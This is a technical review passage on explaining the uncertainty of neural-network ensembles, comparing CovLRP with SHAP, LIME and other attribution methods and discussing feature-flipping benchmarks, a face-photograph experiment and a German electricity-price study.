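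The methods differed most clearly in repeatability. Schiller and colleagues computed each explanation several times with different random seeds and compared how the features were ranked. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means unrelated orders. On the Wine Quality dataset, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.98 for LRP, Integrated Gradients and GI, about 0.12 for LIME and about 0.01 for SHAP.

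Another metric, which measures how evenly the scores are spread, points to a possible reason. Its maximum for 11 features is ln 11, or about 2.40. With dropout, SHAP reached 2.38 and LIME 2.36, against 1.72 for LRP. A value of 2.38 corresponds to spreading the uncertainty equally over 10.8 of the 11 features, and 1.72 to 5.6. SHAP's scores were so nearly equal that tiny random differences decided the ranking.

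This is what one would expect if the attribution method itself is noisy. Let $R_{im}$ be the exact score of feature i for network m, and suppose that random sampling adds an independent error $\varepsilon_{im}$ with mean zero and variance τ². The expected diagonal term is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_m(R_{im}+\varepsilon_{im})\big] = \mathrm{Var}_m(R_{im}) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\tau^2 .$$

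The factor is slightly below 1 because the ensemble's average score absorbs 1/M of the noise. With ten networks, a τ² of 1, and two features whose true variances are 0.2 and 0.1, the expected diag scores are 1.1 and 1.0, so a feature with twice the true variance looks only 10% more important. A variance computed from ten noisy values also typically differs from its expected value by almost half, so chance mostly determines which feature ranks higher.

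Adding up the table does not always reveal the problem. In Shapley sampling, the contributions along each random order sum exactly to the difference between the network's output and its output at the reference point, so the errors cancel across features. The noise inflates the diagonal and makes the interactions more negative by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. For the same reason, marg is correct on average even with noisy Shapley values, though individual scores still fluctuate. Schiller and colleagues tested only diag.

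According to the formula for the noise, randomly sampled attributions are usable with diag if τ² is small compared with the real differences between networks. This is less strict than Schiller and colleagues, who exclude such attributions, and stricter than Bley and colleagues, who allow them. Making τ² that small may take many samples per network. Using the same random orders for every network should also help, because errors that all networks share do not contribute to the variance.

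Schiller and colleagues also moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean and checked whether it rose in the ranking. The metric is the improvement in rank divided by the original rank, so a move from eighth to second place scores 0.75. On Wine Quality, LRP, Integrated Gradients and GI scored about 0.7, while SHAP scored −0.5 and LIME −2.0. The researchers take the negative scores as a sign that the altered features fell in the ranking. This is doubtful for SHAP, because random rankings of 11 features would average about −0.65. The average is negative because a fall from first to last place scores −10, while the opposite move scores only 0.91. On MNIST, where the researchers inverted patches of the image instead, every method, including LRP, scored below zero, and they suspect the metric may be at fault.

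Their new metric compares the diag scores with a formula that approximates how dropout should change the explanations. With dropconnect on Wine Quality, LRP, Integrated Gradients and GI scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, while LIME scored 0.73 and SHAP 0.62. This is a useful check on the computation, but both sides of the comparison are variances of explanations, so agreement between them cannot show that those variances explain why the model is unsure.

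### How far to trust feature flipping

Feature-flipping scores barely reflected the failure of SHAP and LIME. On Wine Quality, LRP scored 1.115, LIME 1.209 and SHAP 1.219 with dropout, while LRP scored 0.898 and SHAP 0.941 with dropconnect. The 2024 benchmark does not include a random order, but SHAP's ranking was nearly random and can serve as a rough substitute. Compared with SHAP, a good explanation improved the score by only 5 to 9 percent.

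Schiller and colleagues then examined the flipping metric itself. Attribution methods mostly agreed on which test inputs got good or bad flipping scores on Wine Quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.821, but hardly agreed on MNIST, where it was 0.036. For a benchmark, it matters more whether the methods rank in the same order on different inputs. That correlation was 0.845 on Wine Quality and 0.261 on MNIST, so the best-scoring method on MNIST depends largely on which images are tested.

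They suggest two reasons. The networks were rarely unsure about MNIST digits, so small changes in $s^2$ could be large in relative terms. Replacing features can also push an input outside the training distribution and create new uncertainty. This problem is worse here than in ordinary flipping tests, because the test measures how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports a related difficulty with medical images, where the results of removal tests changed with the replacement value and there was no clear criterion for choosing that value.

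The 2024 benchmark avoids some of these problems. It uses tabular data, its replacement values depend on the remaining features, and it tests the most uncertain inputs, which have plenty of uncertainty to remove. The poor figures for MNIST therefore do not carry over directly, and on Wine Quality the metric ranked methods consistently. But that consistency may come mainly from separating SHAP and LIME from the other methods. The dropout scores of LRP, Integrated Gradients and GI differed by less than one percent (1.115 to 1.124), so there is little reason to trust flipping for fine distinctions. The steady lead of CovLRP-diag over plain LRP deserves more confidence than the difference between 0.284 and 0.288 that separates CovLRP-diag from CovLRP-marg.

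Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues raised similar doubts about removal tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They found that the metrics they examined were unreliable for their image model, and advised developers not to rely on just one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the advice and adds that evaluations should report where the metrics disagree. Bley and colleagues used only feature flipping to compare methods.

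## Two applications, and what ensemble disagreement leaves out

A feature-flipping score does not show whether people can learn anything useful from an explanation. Bley and colleagues address this with two applications. In one, they look for a gap in a collection of face photographs, and in the other, for reasons German electricity prices are hard to predict.

### Faces without glasses or hats

CelebA is a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with labels for visible features such as eyeglasses. An extension called CelebA-HQ adds masks to 30,000 of the photographs, marking which pixels belong to which feature. Bley and colleagues used these 30,000 as test images. They removed every photograph with eyeglasses from the training data, then trained an ensemble of five VGG-16 networks, a standard design for image recognition, to classify faces as male or female. They then fine-tuned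 a copy of the ensemble by continuing its training on the photographs they had left out. They repeated the experiment with hats.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2% for eyeglasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats. On 30,000 images, each gain eliminates about 90 of roughly 600 mistakes.

Bley and colleagues took the test images that showed the omitted item and picked the 100 whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. They computed a CovLRP-diag score for every pixel and added up the scores within each mask. The omitted item, glasses or a hat, was a primary source of uncertainty in the original ensembles. It contributed much less after fine-tuning, and this drop accounted for most of the overall reduction in uncertainty.

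This confirms a cause that the researchers had created themselves. They chose images with a large fall in uncertainty, so the scores were likely to fall too. The location of the scores is better evidence, because CovLRP-diag could have attributed the original uncertainty to the hair or the background but did not. However, glasses and hats are conspicuous, and an ordinary explanation of the prediction might also highlight them. Bley and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the covariance adds here. They also did not fine-tune a control ensemble on other photographs, which would show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from more training alone.

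In practice, a developer would not know what was missing and would have no mask for it. They would have to notice that hats are highlighted in one heatmap after another. A harder test would be to hide a feature and ask people to identify it from the heatmaps alone.

### Electricity prices during a storm

The electricity study has no planted answer against which to check the explanations. Ten convolutional networks predict the German day-ahead electricity price for each of the next 24 hours. Their inputs are hourly prices from the previous 48 hours, along with renewable production and electricity demand, each given as 24 past hourly values and 24 hourly forecasts. Bley and colleagues trained the networks on data from 2019 and examined their uncertainty, summed over the 24 predicted prices, in February 2020.

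They first had to work around a weakness of LRP, which gives no relevance to an input of exactly zero. In centred data a zero is just an average value, and average demand can matter as much as any other. They therefore replaced every value x with four values:

$$x \mapsto (1-x,\; 1+x,\; 2-x,\; 2+x).$$

For example, 0 becomes (1, 1, 2, 2) and 1 becomes (0, 2, 1, 3). At most one of the four values can be zero, so every hour can receive some relevance.

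The recoding has a side effect that Bley and colleagues do not discuss. In a linear network with weights a, b, c and d on the four values, the hour contributes

$$(a+b+2c+2d) + (b-a+d-c)\,x .$$

The first bracket does not depend on x. Two networks can make identical predictions but divide the same constant differently among the hours. Their attributions then differ, which produces own terms and cancelling interactions, as in ensemble B. It is unknown how much this affected the trained networks.

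From 9 to 11 February 2020, storm Sabine passed over Germany and drove wind power to extreme levels. Past prices added to the ensemble's uncertainty when they were negative, which often happens when demand is low and fossil plants cannot easily cut their output. Renewable production was high on all three days but contributed most at night. Low expected demand also contributed at night and on the Sunday. Bley and colleagues also found strong interactions between high renewable production and low demand around midnight.

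To keep the interactions readable, Bley and colleagues considered only pairs of values for the same time and grouped them into six-hour blocks. They also divided the interactions by the own terms, which turns covariances into correlations. With only ten networks, sizeable correlations can arise by chance, so the strongest links on a single night are weak evidence. They are still a reasonable source of hypotheses, which is how the researchers used them.

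Bley and colleagues hypothesize that prices can become more volatile when residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production, is low. Fossil producers then have to reduce output, which can be expensive, so some may prefer to sell electricity below cost. They argue that the volatility can arise because prices then depend less on supply.

A small linear example shows why residual demand would produce such an interaction. Leaving the recoding aside, let d be demand and r renewable production, both measured from their averages, and suppose each network predicts $y_m = w_m(d-r)$. The covariance table then adds up to

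$$s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(w)\,(d^2 + r^2 - 2dr).$$

If Var(w) = 1, a windy night with r = 2 and d = −1 has an uncertainty of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and the interaction contributes almost half of it. On an equally windy but busy day, with d = 1, the uncertainty is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. However, this model is as uncertain when residual demand is unusually high as when it is unusually low, because the formula squares the difference. The trained networks were mainly uncertain when residual demand was low, so the linear example can't fully explain their uncertainty.

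Bley and colleagues checked the hypothesis over all of February. The uncertainty tended to rise as residual demand fell, and the combined contribution of demand and renewable production was consistently high when residual demand was at its lowest. They take this as a sign of more than correlation. The second observation adds only a little to the first, because the contributions sum to roughly the total uncertainty. When the total is high, at least one of the three series must have a high score, and the check shows that past prices were not the only one.

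February also includes the three days that suggested the hypothesis. Bley and colleagues also used 2020 as the validation year, stopping training when the networks' error on that year's data was lowest. That probably did not create the pattern, but a year they had not used or another country's market would be a stronger test.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that nights with so much wind and so little demand may have been rare in 2019. The networks would then have disagreed for the same reason as with the hats, and more data from such nights would largely solve the problem. Bley and colleagues conclude instead that, as renewable production grows, models based on supply and demand will no longer predict prices precisely. That conclusion requires the prices themselves to have become less predictable, which disagreement between networks cannot show.

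### Disagreement and volatility

Iversen and colleagues object that the method of Bley and colleagues is limited to ensembles and cannot explain aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from noise in the data. The objection matters for the electricity study because volatility is largely noise when a model lacks the information to predict it.

Suppose that under certain conditions the price is 20 or 60 euros with equal probability, and that the training data contain many such hours. Networks trained to minimise squared error will all learn to predict about 40, so their variance $s^2$ will be close to zero, while the price has a variance of 400. CovLRP would have almost nothing to explain when a trader most needs a warning. Networks can disagree somewhat because each may fit the noise differently, but this disagreement shrinks with more training data, while the price remains just as volatile.

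Bley and colleagues decided against computing past volatility from the prices and training a network to predict it directly, on the grounds that such a network may be overconfident on unseen data. That is a good reason to look at disagreement as well, but it does not make disagreement a measure of volatility. Comparing $s^2$ with actual price swings would have helped, but they report no such comparison.

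Iversen and colleagues' own method, which applies ordinary attribution methods to a variance that the network itself predicts, deals with noise directly. The mean $\hat\mu$ and the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ come from training the network to minimise

$$\log \hat\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2},$$

averaged over the training data. The fraction penalises a variance that is too small for the errors the network makes, and the logarithm penalises one that is too large. In the example, every error is 20 euros in one direction or the other, so the best value for $\hat\sigma^2$ is 400. Because this training can be unstable, they first train with ordinary squared error and switch to the new formula afterwards. An existing network can therefore be extended without starting again.

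In one test, they used artificial data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the mean and five the amount of noise. Shapley values for the variance output identified all five. In another, they added five artificial noise features to data on red wine. Shapley values recovered 85% of these features on average, compared with 62% for LRP, 41% for the method of Watson and colleagues and 38% for CLUE.

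They also made 500,000 images that each contain a white digit and a grey one. For an image with a white 7 and a grey 2, the correct answer is drawn from a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 2. LRP did best here. It put most of the relevance for the variance on the grey digit, while Integrated Gradients divided the relevance about equally between the digits. The network had separate branches for the mean and the variance, which probably made the task easier.

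Iversen and colleagues did not test CovLRP. It would probably do poorly on the digits, because an ensemble trained on so many examples should agree about the mean, leaving little variance to attribute. But training does not force a learned variance to rise for kinds of input missing from the training data, so it could easily stay low for a hat or an unprecedented storm. Iversen and colleagues recommend using explanations of epistemic uncertainty, such as CovLRP, alongside their own.

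Explaining the variance output does not always reveal something new. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to both outputs of a network that corrects gyroscope readings. Readings from the same axis dominated both explanations.

### How much ignorance an ensemble reveals

Besides leaving out noise, $s^2$ also misses some of what the model does not know, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position*. Their first reason is bias, an error that all the networks share. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely, made every network miss the oscillations in much the same way. Because the networks agreed, the ensemble's variance was low even though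 their predictions were wrong.

Each network in this experiment also had a variance output, which rose in the same region. A learned variance reflects all of the error around the predicted mean. If f is the true mean and σ² the true noise, it approaches

$$\sigma^2 + (f-\hat\mu)^2 .$$

The network's variance output therefore includes the network's own error as if it were noise. This is also a problem for Iversen and colleagues' method, because an explanation of the variance output may point to features that the network has failed to use properly.

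Their second reason is that all members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset. The full variance of a prediction has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(\hat\mu)\big]}_{\text{randomness in training}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[\hat\mu]\big)}_{\text{choice of data}} .$$

Here D is the dataset and the seed fixes the random choices in training. A deep ensemble measures only the first part, and only for one dataset. To estimate both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The total variance was larger than the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of ten, and they advise treating such ensemble estimates as lower bounds. In the electricity study, $s^2$ therefore does not measure how the predictions would differ if 2019 had been a windier year.

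How much ensemble disagreement leaves out depends on the problem. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) retrained classifiers on randomly reweighted versions of their data and separated the same two parts. Randomness in training was the larger part, which would explain why deep ensembles work well in practice. However, reweighting can only vary the data one already has, so it can't add hats to a set of photographs that contains none.

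*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a less favourable case. Graph neural networks, which process data such as road networks, converged to nearly the same predictions from different starting points. They still agreed when the test data differed from the training data and their errors grew. In such an ensemble, $s^2$ stays small, so there is little disagreement to explain.

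A more basic problem is that the variance may not reflect a shortage of data when networks have more parameters than training examples. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) studied a simplified network whose hidden neurons are random and fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such networks equals a single, infinitely wide one. In this setting, the variance is therefore the expected squared difference between a network of limited size and the infinitely wide version. It shows how much the prediction would change with a larger network, which need not match how much it would change with more data. Fully trained networks are more complicated, but the result is a reason for caution, particularly with large networks and a single year of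 prices.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an exact formula for linear models that fit their training data perfectly. If α is the standard deviation of the random starting weights, the variance for an input x is

$$s^2 = \alpha^2\,\lVert P x \rVert^2 ,$$

where P keeps only the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. Doubling α quadruples the uncertainty, although the data are the same. The size of $s^2$ is thus partly an accident of how one sets up the training.

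An explanation of $s^2$ suffers less from this than $s^2$ itself. In the same linear model, the covariance of the weights is α²P, so the covariance table becomes

$$\mathcal{E}(s^2) = \alpha^2\, P \odot xx^\top .$$

Changing α multiplies every cell by the same number, so each feature's share stays the same. The shares depend on which directions the training data fail to cover, which is what a user would want to know in the case of the missing hats. This holds exactly only for linear models, but it suggests that CovLRP may be more reliable for identifying where the uncertainty comes from than for measuring how much there is.

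### Explaining other measures of uncertainty

An ensemble can cover noise as well if each network has its own variance output, an option that *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) mentions for networks that replace engineering simulations. The total variance is then the average of the learned variances plus the variance of the predicted means:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \hat\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

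LRP can explain the first sum and CovLRP the second. For prices, both explanations are in squared euros, so one could compare them to see whether a feature matters because of noise or because the networks disagree about it. Errors the networks share would still end up in the first sum.

Bley and colleagues propose a different extension, to mixture density networks, but do not carry it out. A mixture density network predicts several bell curves at once, each with a weight $\pi_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. For the price that is either 20 or 60, it could predict two narrow curves with equal weights. The variance of the whole prediction is

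$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k \pi_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The second sum has the same form as $s^2$, with the curves in place of the networks, and it correctly comes to 400 in the example. A weighted covariance of the explanations of the means would divide it among the features. But the weights also depend on the input, so the covariance would miss a feature that only determines whether the second curve is present, because that feature would affect the weights but not the means.

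When a model predicts prices for all 24 hours of a day, adding up the hourly variances ignores whether the hours vary together. If every network that predicts a high price at noon also predicts a high price at one o'clock, the cost of buying power for both hours is more uncertain than if the deviations cancel, yet the sum of the variances can be the same. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) address this by computing Shapley values for entropy for each hour separately, for each hour given the earlier ones, and for all hours jointly. In an artificial example, a feature that changed only the correlation between outputs scored zero in the separate analysis but had a large effect in the other two. Their method does not by itself distinguish noise from lack of knowledge. CovLRP could handle a simple version of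 the problem by explaining the variance of the day's average price instead of the sum of the hourly variances.

Other researchers avoid ensembles altogether. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a network to reconstruct its input from its own internal representation, on the assumption that it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Their measure is

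$$\sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j - \hat x_j\rvert ,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the reconstructed value of feature j and $\omega_j$ its share of the attribution for the prediction. The uncertainty is a sum over features from the start, so each term serves as that feature's explanation.

Their model wrongly classified one man as having lung cancer, and over half of the uncertainty came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist said that one would need to know how much he smoked. On the lung cancer data, the measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the model's error, compared with 0.18 for a deep ensemble and 0.68 for entropy. On the colorectal cancer data, entropy did better (0.70 against 0.60). The measure also shares a weakness with $s^2$: if the inputs are familiar and only the outcome is noisy, as with the price of 20 or 60 euros, the reconstruction can be perfect and the reported uncertainty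 zero.
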